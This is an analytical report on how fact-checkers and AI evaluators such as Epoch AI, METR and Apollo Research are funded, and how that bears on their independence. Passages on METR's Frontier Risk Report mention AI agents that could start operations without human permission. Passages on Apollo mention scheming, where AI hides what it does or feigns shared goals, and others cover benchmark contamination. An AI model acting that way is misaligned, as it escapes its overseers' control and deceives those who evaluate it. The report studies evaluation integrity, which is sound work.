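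The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, has a unit that publishes corrections of claims about the government. In April 2023 the information technology ministry changed the rules for online platforms to give such a unit's verdicts legal consequences. Social media companies would have to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that the unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading". A company that didn't comply risked losing its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for users' posts.

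Meta's programme at least separated ratings from penalties. Under the Indian rules, the government would judge claims about its own conduct, and platforms would have a strong reason to delete whatever it rejected. The fact-checking unit's members would probably all be government appointees, according to Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024).

An official unit has some merit. If a forged notice announces that a welfare payment has ended, the ministry concerned is the best source on whether it issued the notice. That justifies letting the government publish a prompt denial, but not making platforms act on the denial, especially when the dispute is over whether a policy worked or how many people died in a disaster.

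The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. In January 2024 the two judges hearing the case disagreed. Justice G.S. Patel held that the rule let the government decide the truth about its own affairs, and that platforms would remove lawful posts to protect themselves. Justice Neela Gokhale thought the challenge was premature because it rested largely on fears of misuse, as Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023* recounts. She also argued that a platform could respond with a disclaimer instead of removing the post.

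On 20 March 2024, before a third judge had broken the tie, the government formally named the Press Information Bureau's unit as its fact-check unit under the rule, in a notification quoted by the Supreme Court of India (2024). The Supreme Court suspended the notification until the High Court had finished with the case.

Justice A.S. Chandurkar sided with Patel on 20 September 2024. Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* sets out the reasoning:

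- The constitution allows the state to restrict speech only on certain grounds, and the right to free speech doesn't include a "right to the truth" that the state could enforce.
- The rule applied to a statement online but not to the same statement in print, and Chandurkar saw no good reason for the difference.
- The unit was "in a sense" the "arbiter in its own cause", and the chance to challenge its decisions in court later was not an adequate safeguard.
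- The rule did not define "fake", "false" or "misleading", which left the unit too much discretion.
- Platforms would censor lawful material to avoid losing their legal protection.

The government had asked the court to save the rule by reading it narrowly. Chandurkar replied that limiting it to fake or false information would mean deleting the word "misleading", and so rewriting the rule. The court formally struck the rule down on 26 September, according to SabrangIndia's *By striking down the IT Amendment Rules 2023 as unconstitutional*.

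The objection about judging one's own cause is the most relevant to funding. It would have remained even if the government had defined every term and appointed scrupulous staff, because the staff would still have worked for the party whose conduct was in dispute. This objection applies less directly to government AI evaluators, which mostly judge companies' products. The other objections concern the unit's power over speech, and most of them would apply even to a fully independent fact-checker if platforms had to enforce its verdicts.

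The government appealed. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed that three judges would hear the case but refused to suspend the High Court's ruling. Chief Justice Surya Kant said that false content could be dangerous and affect public institutions, but that any regulation would need clear safeguards. When the challengers asked who would decide what was fake, the government answered, "when we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire's *Apex Court Urges Balance*. That answer lends some support to Chandurkar's complaint about vagueness. The court appears not to have issued a final judgment by early December 2026.

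The unit has continued to work. According to an order of the Delhi High Court (2026), it published a clarification on 10 June 2026 about social media claims concerning a visit by Kiren Rijiju, the parliamentary affairs minister. The government can still order platforms to block material under a separate law with its own procedure. But while the Bombay ruling stands, a platform that leaves up a post the unit has called false does not risk losing its safe harbour under the 2023 rule.

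## Epoch AI and FrontierMath: a benchmark whose funder was disclosed late

Readers could usually find out that Meta or a government was paying a fact-checker. But for six weeks in late 2024, the public did not know that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had produced for testing AI models. Epoch AI was using the problems to compare models from OpenAI and its competitors.

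FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, on subjects from number theory to algebraic geometry. Most would take a specialist hours or days to solve. None of the six models that Epoch tested at launch solved more than 2%.

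### Why the answers had to stay secret

The model submits a number or some other exact mathematical object, and a computer compares it with the recorded answer. The problems are designed so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. But nobody marks the reasoning, so a model that has memorised an answer gets the same credit as one that worked it out. A published answer can end up in a model's training data without anyone intending it. Epoch therefore used only unpublished problems, had contributors sign non-disclosure agreements, and told them not to discuss the problems by email.

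A developer that has the problems can also benefit without training on them. Suppose it builds ten experimental versions of a model, tests each on FrontierMath and keeps the best. If it repeats this often enough, its models will become better suited to the benchmark, even though no answers enter the training data. It also learns which research ideas work, using a test its competitors cannot run.

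### From the launch to the apology

Epoch launched FrontierMath on 8 November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It had already asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the company's role, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before 20 December, when it announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of about 25%. About seven hours before the announcement, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that OpenAI had funded the benchmark or had the answers.

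In January 2025 an Epoch contractor posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. The contractor complained that many of the problem writers had not known about the funding, and said OpenAI was rumoured to have the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, confirmed in a reply that OpenAI had a large fraction of them. He apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

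The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", according to Meyer (2025) in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Epoch had published a fuller statement by 24 January, according to a running log of the dispute in *bruce's Shortform*.

### What OpenAI owned and what contributors knew

That statement, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, sets out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, and permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

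The 50 problems were to be a holdout set, meaning test material that a developer cannot study in advance. If a model does much better on the problems whose answers its developer has than on the holdout set, it may have memorised answers. In his first apology, Besiroglu had written that the holdout set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", which wrongly implied that it already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set "we are developing", The Decoder reported. The safeguard was therefore not in place when OpenAI announced its score.

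The contract only partly explains why Epoch failed to inform contributors. It barred Epoch from naming OpenAI, but Epoch admits it could have said that the sponsor was an AI company. It told only some of the mathematicians this.

OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. An OpenAI employee, Nat McAleese, also denied that the company had used them to guide o3's development in any way. Several people on LessWrong urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor replied that this would offer little reassurance, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept its promise. That is true, but a written promise would still have been useful, because breaking it would carry more legal risk if an employee revealed the breach.

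### Why OpenAI and Epoch got different scores for o3

On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own result for o3, which OpenAI had just released. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports a score of about 10%. The result looked bad for OpenAI, coming three months after the funding dispute, but it has several innocent explanations.

The two tests used different models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was not the model it had previewed in December and had less computing power for each answer. ARC Prize, a nonprofit with its own reasoning benchmark, saw a large drop too, on private problems that OpenAI did not own. The preview had scored 76% on them, or 88% with the limits on computing lifted, while the released model scored 53% at its medium setting. The comparison is imperfect, however, because OpenAI had trained the preview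 on much of ARC's other data.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may also have got better results from o3 by using better supporting software or letting it compute for longer. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) points out that OpenAI's charts for an earlier model, o1, included scores that counted only the model's most common answer out of 64 attempts. Epoch's own test may have been somewhat strict. Models kept reaching its limit on how much text they could process per problem, so Epoch raised the limit tenfold in November 2025.

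The sets of problems also differed, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. This could account for much of the gap but probably not all of it. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed every problem that Epoch added, it would still have scored about 16% (45 out of 290). By coincidence, this is close to the 15.8% that OpenAI later gave for the released o3 in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025).

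The smaller o3-mini model showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported a score of over 32% and Epoch reported 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, which quotes Epoch as saying it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods.

None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems. If the model had memorised the answers, Epoch's score would have been raised too, so matching scores would not have cleared OpenAI either. The gap between the two scores does show that a developer's headline figure can be a poor guide to how the released product performs, which would be worth knowing even if OpenAI had never paid Epoch.

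### What the holdout problems have shown

The holdout set is better evidence on memorisation. Epoch eventually withheld the solutions to 53 of the 290 unpublished problems in the main set, Tiers 1–3. OpenAI also commissioned a harder set, Tier 4, and Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of its 48 unpublished problems. Withholding the questions gives stronger protection, because a developer that has them can pay mathematicians to answer them.

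Epoch has published separate results for several of OpenAI's later models, including in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

| Model | Problem set | Solved, where OpenAI had the answers | Solved, where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
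| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, the models did better on the problems OpenAI had never been given, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The withheld problems may be easier. To check, Epoch could compare the results with those of a Google model, since Google had the answers to neither group. On Tiers 1–3, the models did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but with only 53 solutions withheld, chance alone could easily produce a ten-point difference.

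These results are reassuring about OpenAI's later models, but they can't show whether the o3 preview was clean, because OpenAI tested that model itself before the holdout set existed.

Epoch's own tests can expose the withheld questions, as when it ran GPT-5.2 Pro through the ChatGPT website. To keep its data secure, Epoch tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers, which is possible only when a developer lets others run its model.

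### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. Its FrontierMath results pages now disclose that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, also mentions the funding.

Epoch AI's public list of donors also covers its work for companies. OpenAI appears three times, once for the development of FrontierMath and twice for further jobs in 2026. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic also appear. The list gives sums for nearly all the donations but none for the company contracts, so readers cannot tell how much of Epoch's income came from OpenAI. Epoch may also leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. One LessWrong commenter used job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.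 Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small interest in the industry's success that a client list would not show.

Some later agreements look better. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model, without a non-disclosure agreement. Epoch published a Tier 4 score of 2%, or one problem out of 48, and noted that connection errors had affected eight of the others. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that when Epoch tested a Google DeepMind system in 2026, Epoch's staff typed in the problems, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of the 48, but according to the paper it had no limit on computing, unlike most models tested on FrontierMath.

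Epoch has created a separate benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, from questions that nobody had solved when it chose them. A computer can check a proposed solution without an answer key, so there was none to leak. Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot, though OpenAI later became a client for work on the checking software.

The biggest correction concerned errors in the problems, not funding. At launch, Epoch estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version, released that June, corrected or removed 42% of them (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). The errors probably survived partly because the problems were secret and few mathematicians could check them. In response to the funding dispute, someone on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean had called for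 open benchmarks without non-disclosure agreements (Lean Community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025)). Public problems would attract more scrutiny, but models could also train on them.

The errors in the answer key offer another way to look for memorisation, because a model that solves a problem correctly should not match a wrong answer. If OpenAI's models often matched the wrong answers that OpenAI held, and other developers' models did not, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI's models had been trained on the key. Epoch has the records it would need to check this.

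### What earlier disclosure would have prevented

The contributors had the clearest grievance, and Epoch could have avoided it by telling them privately that OpenAI was the funder. Some may have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, and would not have worked for OpenAI. Others might have asked for more money, since people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than from a rich company.

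Earlier disclosure would also have changed how people read the 25% score. For about a month, most readers could reasonably assume that o3 had been tested on problems its developer had never seen. Naming the funder would not have been enough to correct this, because Epoch thanked OpenAI on 20 December and readers still could not have known that the company held the answers. A funding page like the one the International Fact-Checking Network requires would not have helped either, because it can omit the terms of a deal, and a payment made in 2024 might not appear on it until 2025.

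Even with full disclosure, readers could not have known how many points to take off OpenAI's 25% score. People discount biased advice too little even in simple experiments, and here the right discount might have been zero. To find out, Epoch needed a set of problems withheld from OpenAI, ready before the company announced its score, and a chance to run the model on them itself.

A holdout set would not have stopped OpenAI from using the other problems to guide its research. Epoch could have prevented that only by withholding every problem, and OpenAI might not have paid for a benchmark on those terms. Epoch depends less on such a deal now because Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, more than ten times the highest estimate of what FrontierMath cost.

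## METR: no money from developers, but dependence on their access

METR avoided the trouble Epoch AI had over FrontierMath by refusing developers' money. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano founded. METR is unusually frank about its remaining conflicts of interest, and its critics take much of their best evidence from its disclosures.

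### Who pays METR

METR is funded by donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, according to *AI evaluation and safety research*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer.

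METR accepts no money from AI companies and charges nothing for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct, which is stricter than AVERI's rule. But the rule on METR's website does not mention investors, so METR can take money from Schmidt Sciences despite Eric Schmidt's investment in Anthropic.

Governments provide some of METR's income. The UK AI Security Institute supports it, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR describes the European contract as a small part of its income. These payments are less worrying than money from developers would be, because METR mostly judges companies.

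Developers do give METR free use of their models. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits over six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is nearly as much as Meta's programme paid Full Fact in all of 2025. The credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their list price, but without them METR would have had to find the money or do a smaller analysis.

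METR's list of supporters ends with "many others" and gives no amounts. Its confidentiality policy covers information about funding and relationships with developers, as well as secrets about unreleased models, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Some donors may have good reasons for privacy, but readers can't work out from the list how much METR depends on any one of them.

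### The conflict-of-interest policy

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and, in each assessment, to disclose any that remain. To decide which conflicts matter, staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and what the person involved contributed to the work, then imagine publishing all of it. The conflict matters if a reasonable person unconnected with METR would then have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

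Suppose an evaluator left OpenAI three months ago. Most people probably wouldn't mind if she only maintained the software that ran the evaluations, but many would mind if she wrote the conclusions about OpenAI. The test rightly distinguishes the two cases, and it doesn't require anyone to prove that she was biased.

The test's obvious weakness is that METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think. People who know a colleague to be honest will tend to overestimate how much a stranger would trust her. METR could check its guesses cheaply by showing anonymised descriptions of past conflicts to a few dozen people outside the field. The test as Bak-Coleman quotes it also covers only the staff on a particular assessment, so it would miss a conflict that affects METR as a whole, such as its need to stay on good terms with developers.

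### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

In its earliest work with developers, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in 2023. It worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR later asked people not to describe this work as auditing and called it informal pilots or research collaborations.

The terms had improved by May 2026, when METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer. Each developer then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

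None of the four could veto that report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them rather than to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. But each could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its information. Each could also redact its non-public information or have METR anonymize it. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

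METR found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but could not have kept them going against a serious effort to stop them.

METR admits that its need for "strong working relationships with companies" influenced the project's design, including the offer of a silent exit, and some judgment calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

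Leaving out a claim you can't defend is ordinary editing, so that admission seems fairly mild. Avoiding comparisons is a more serious problem. If one of the four developers had much weaker safeguards than the others, the public would want to know which one, and naming it would give that developer more reason to improve. A report that said only that some developers had weak safeguards could be accurate and still not help readers choose between them.

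Because developers could leave silently, the public report would look the same if a fifth had joined, disliked its private report and left. METR lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments, but Amazon is not in this report. It may have taken part in a separate pilot, though readers can't tell under these terms.

METR was open about these limits in the report, writing that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It was less open with its donors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for them, called the work the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind to date and did not mention the silent exit. Depending on donors gives an evaluator a reason to present its work favourably, which is a different bias from favouring a developer.

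METR did not get the better terms for all of its work, either. A month later, it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and warned readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post (METR, 2026).

There is also evidence that METR publishes conclusions developers won't like. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's next such report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

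METR did not lose its access after the May criticism. In October Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This is reassuring, but it is one developer's response to one kind of criticism. It also provides no evidence about any milder criticisms that METR decided not to make.

### What critics say about METR's ties

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators such as METR at every frontier developer and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The newsletter writer Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and not independent enough for this role, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Two months later, Bak-Coleman described a wider pattern among evaluators, in which billionaires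 invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) then listed gaps in the AEF-1 standard.

The news site Axios also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

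The evidence for these ties varies:

| Alleged tie | Raised by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some METR staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and METR shares a research centre with some of those employees | Gyges | A disclosure by METR, which Gyges quotes |
| An investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to a member of the OpenAI foundation's board | Curi | Axios's reporting, which does not name the investigator; the METR spokesperson's reply concerned the timing |
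| An Anthropic employee left to join METR | Curi | A post by Joe Benton, to which Axios links; METR now lists Benton among its technical staff |
| Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI | Bak-Coleman | Cunningham's own website and the report's credits, as cited by Bak-Coleman; METR's staff list confirms the current job |
| An evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it | Bak-Coleman | Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures in METR's own assessment |
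| Donors to evaluators also invest in AI developers | Bak-Coleman | True of at least one METR donor, through Schmidt Sciences and Eric Schmidt |
| Coefficient Giving's money reached METR through the RAND Corporation, a research organisation | Gyges | Gyges's account; neither organisation is on METR's public list, which is incomplete |

On the family tie, METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR published its findings on 26 August, and Axios covered the appointment on 9 September. Filling a board seat usually takes longer than two weeks, so it would be more useful to know when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing it. The reply reported by Axios does not include that date. Whether there was a conflict of interest does not depend on the findings, which were hardly flattering to OpenAI.

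The job talks took place during METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Under AEF-1, evaluators only have to say whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so METR could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 should also cover recent jobs and pending offers. According to Bak-Coleman, METR disclosed more than the standard required.

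Even so, by METR's own test, many reasonable people would probably trust an assessment less if they learned that one of its authors hoped to work for the company. How much less would depend on what that person did, which Bak-Coleman does not say.

Gyges's argument about money is harder to assess. Gyges says that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would go to METR, but concedes that this can't be proved. Even without such an understanding, the grant would connect METR to an investor in Anthropic indirectly, through Coefficient Giving and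 RAND.

It is unclear which way these donors would push METR. A donor with shares in Anthropic could lose money if METR published something damaging to the company. But a donor who worried about that could choose not to fund METR, and many of METR's donors presumably give because they think advanced AI is dangerous. Curi reports that people have singled out METR for its ties to effective altruism, a movement for using evidence to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear an AI catastrophe. Critics therefore suspect METR both of going easy on developers and of being too alarmed about what they build.

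Even if both suspicions about METR's verdicts are wrong, donors could still have a large influence on which subjects it studies. METR studies loss of control, and an evaluator funded by trade unions or children's charities might have studied something else. Such influence is not improper, but evaluators that share a few donors may neglect the same subjects.

Bak-Coleman's main concern is how this looks to the public. He asks how people would feel about evaluators of oil companies funded by charities with similar ties to the oil industry. Most would rightly be suspicious. A suspicious reader of METR's reports would have trouble finding out whether the suspicion was justified, because much of the evidence is confidential. Gyges's suggestion that an accounting firm publicly review METR for conflicts of interest seems helpful here, because the firm could inspect METR's donor records and staff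 declarations without publishing them all.

### METR's lack of authority

Gyges's other complaint is that Anthropic can remove METR, and METR's staff know it, whereas a bank cannot send away its supervisors, who work for a government. This complaint would apply even if METR had no ties to anyone.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, partly agrees. Writing in a personal capacity, she called talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks verification is a worthwhile aim for which the science is not ready, whereas Gyges thinks that presenting METR as a check on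 Anthropic could be an attempt to evade real regulation.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, makes a harsher critique. It argues that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, but that evaluations shift the burden of proof, so evaluators end up having to show that the systems are dangerous. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report partly answers this, because METR put the burden on Anthropic and found its argument inadequate, but Anthropic was still free to proceed.

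Legislation can supply some of the missing authority. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. But "commission" suggests that developers will still choose their auditors, so an auditor who wants to be rehired may be tempted to be lenient.

### The shortage of qualified evaluators

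AI companies and safety officials defend these ties by pointing out that the research community has always been small and close-knit. They told Axios that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating what models can do. The companies and officials have an interest in saying this, but it is largely true. Someone who has helped to build a monitoring system will be better at spotting what another company's system lacks. METR publicly lists 27 technical staff, and if it excluded everyone with a friend or former colleague at a leading developer, it might not have enough people to do the work.

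Overlapping ties are also common elsewhere in the field. Bak-Coleman notes that in April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it part-owns an assessor of its main competitor. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid it.

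The shortage of experts justifies hiring people from developers, but it is a much weaker reason to let them judge a company they recently left or hope to join. Medicine has the same shortage, since the leading specialists on a drug have often worked with its maker. Bak-Coleman cites a policy that two American heart associations apply to their guideline panels. A member with a tie to a company whose product competes with one under review may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

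METR could do something similar. A former OpenAI researcher could explain to colleagues how OpenAI's systems work, and someone else could write the conclusions about OpenAI. Anyone in job talks with a developer could move to another project until the talks ended. METR's assessments would sometimes take longer, but with $71 million in new commitments it can probably pay for the extra time.

Because fact-checkers' evidence is public, they can be more lenient about conflicts of interest, as Health Feedback was with its reviewers on abortion. Most of METR's evidence isn't public, so it has more reason to keep people with conflicts away from the final judgment.

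### Dependence on access compared with dependence on fees

Developers provide none of METR's cash income, so METR would easily meet the financial auditors' limit on income from one client. But that limit does not address METR's main vulnerability, which is that any developer could end METR's work on the developer's internal systems by withdrawing access. An evaluator can in principle replace a lost fee, but not lost access to a developer's unreleased models.

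METR's record shows how much it relies on developers' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, from GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three, produced without any company involvement, covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download. METR can also test an American model without help once it is on sale, but by then the developer may have been using it internally for months.

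Even a selfless evaluator would feel this pressure and might soften its wording in response. In the Hugging Face report, the investigators wrote that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this concern influenced their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They were worried partly about the public losing information, as well as about METR losing an invitation. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, although they stand by its substance.

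The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), defines independence mainly in terms of ownership, commercial business and payment that depends on findings. METR appears to meet these conditions. Anthropic goes further and says an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. It is hard to see how anyone who tests Anthropic's unreleased models could fully meet the operational requirement unless a law guaranteed access.

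Refusing fees still protects METR's finances if a developer cuts off its access. An evaluator that earns most of its income from developers may have to dismiss staff if it loses one of them, but METR would keep its donors. It could also go on studying other companies' models and tell the public that this developer had shut it out. The threat of going public is most of METR's leverage. That leverage has probably grown since Anthropic and other companies pledged in 2026 to work with outside evaluators, because breaking a public promise is more embarrassing than declining a private request.

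METR gave up much of this leverage in advance by letting companies withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without being named. It may have had to, since the companies might not have joined a first attempt on stricter terms. Four developers have now taken part and seen the result, so METR could reasonably insist on naming every company that joins or leaves later rounds. Developers could still keep their secrets and withdraw when they liked, but their withdrawal would be public.

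## Apollo Research and Accenture: evaluators paid by the developer they assess

METR can refuse developers' money because philanthropists give it enough. Apollo Research and Accenture charge the developers whose models they test. Apollo is a small specialist that looks for scheming, in which an AI system hides what it is doing or pretends to share its developers' goals. Accenture is a large consulting firm that agreed in September 2026 to work inside Anthropic evaluating its models. Accenture's conflict of interest is more complicated than Apollo's because it also does a great deal of other business with Anthropic.

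### The case for charging

Few people can do this work. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes in the field employed only a few hundred people full-time. Developers want to hire the same people and can pay them very well. An evaluator that doesn't charge has to offer lower salaries, find generous donors or do less testing.

Donations are also unreliable. In December 2024 Apollo was still looking for donors, writing in Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) that it had "room for funding". Donations may also have ties to developers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of such money, some $40 billion a year, depends on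 two AI companies' stock market listings. An evaluator that relied on those donations would have an indirect interest in the share prices of companies it might assess.

Another advantage of a fee is that outsiders can compare it with other fees. Testing is becoming a market. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, describes a commercial firm called Alice that has raised $140 million and red-teams models (tries to make them misbehave) for Anthropic, Google and Cohere. If most firms would do a job for about $500,000 and a developer pays $5 million, the difference looks like a reward for something other than the testing. Outsiders can't check grants this way because grants have no going rate.

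This is probably the best argument for charging, but it works only if outsiders can see the fee. The evaluator must also receive nothing else of value from the developer, or the developer could pay a normal price for the evaluation and reward the evaluator in some other way.

### Apollo's rules of November 2025

Apollo generally asks its clients to pay "fair market value". It treats this as an arrangement for the time being, until other ways of funding evaluators become practical. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules:

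- Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It excludes any employee with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluations of that organisation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The ban on other grants and investments is the most valuable of these, because it stops a developer from adding a large "research grant" to a modest fee when it likes the results. Fact-checkers have accepted looser terms. Full Fact, for example, received a separate grant from Meta, which Apollo's rule would have prohibited.

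The rule on employees is weaker because it applies only to interests in the organisation under evaluation. An employee with Anthropic shares could apparently help to evaluate OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. It is also unclear whether a possible job counts as a financial interest. If it doesn't, someone in job talks with a developer, like the METR evaluator who was talking to Anthropic, could keep assessing that developer. Apollo describes these rules as "some details" of an internal policy, so the full version may be stricter.

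The published rules don't include a promise to disclose fees, so readers mostly can't compare Apollo's prices with others' and have to take its word that it charges the market rate. Full Fact, by contrast, publishes what it receives from Meta.

### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo wrote those rules while operating under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money for projects without their own charitable status. Less than two months later, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It said demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit.

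The new company raised money from ten named investors, led by the venture capital firm 50Y. None of the ten is a leading AI developer, so the investment seems consistent with Apollo's rules. But the rules would also allow an investor that owned shares in a developer. Philanthropists still fund part of Apollo's governance work and research.

Apollo raised the money mainly to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents as they write software. Its first target customers are companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", which must include some of the developers it evaluates. If one of them bought the monitoring tool, the payment would be neither a grant nor an investment, and the published rules would not prevent it. A new product with few competitors has no obvious market price, so a developer could overpay without anyone noticing.

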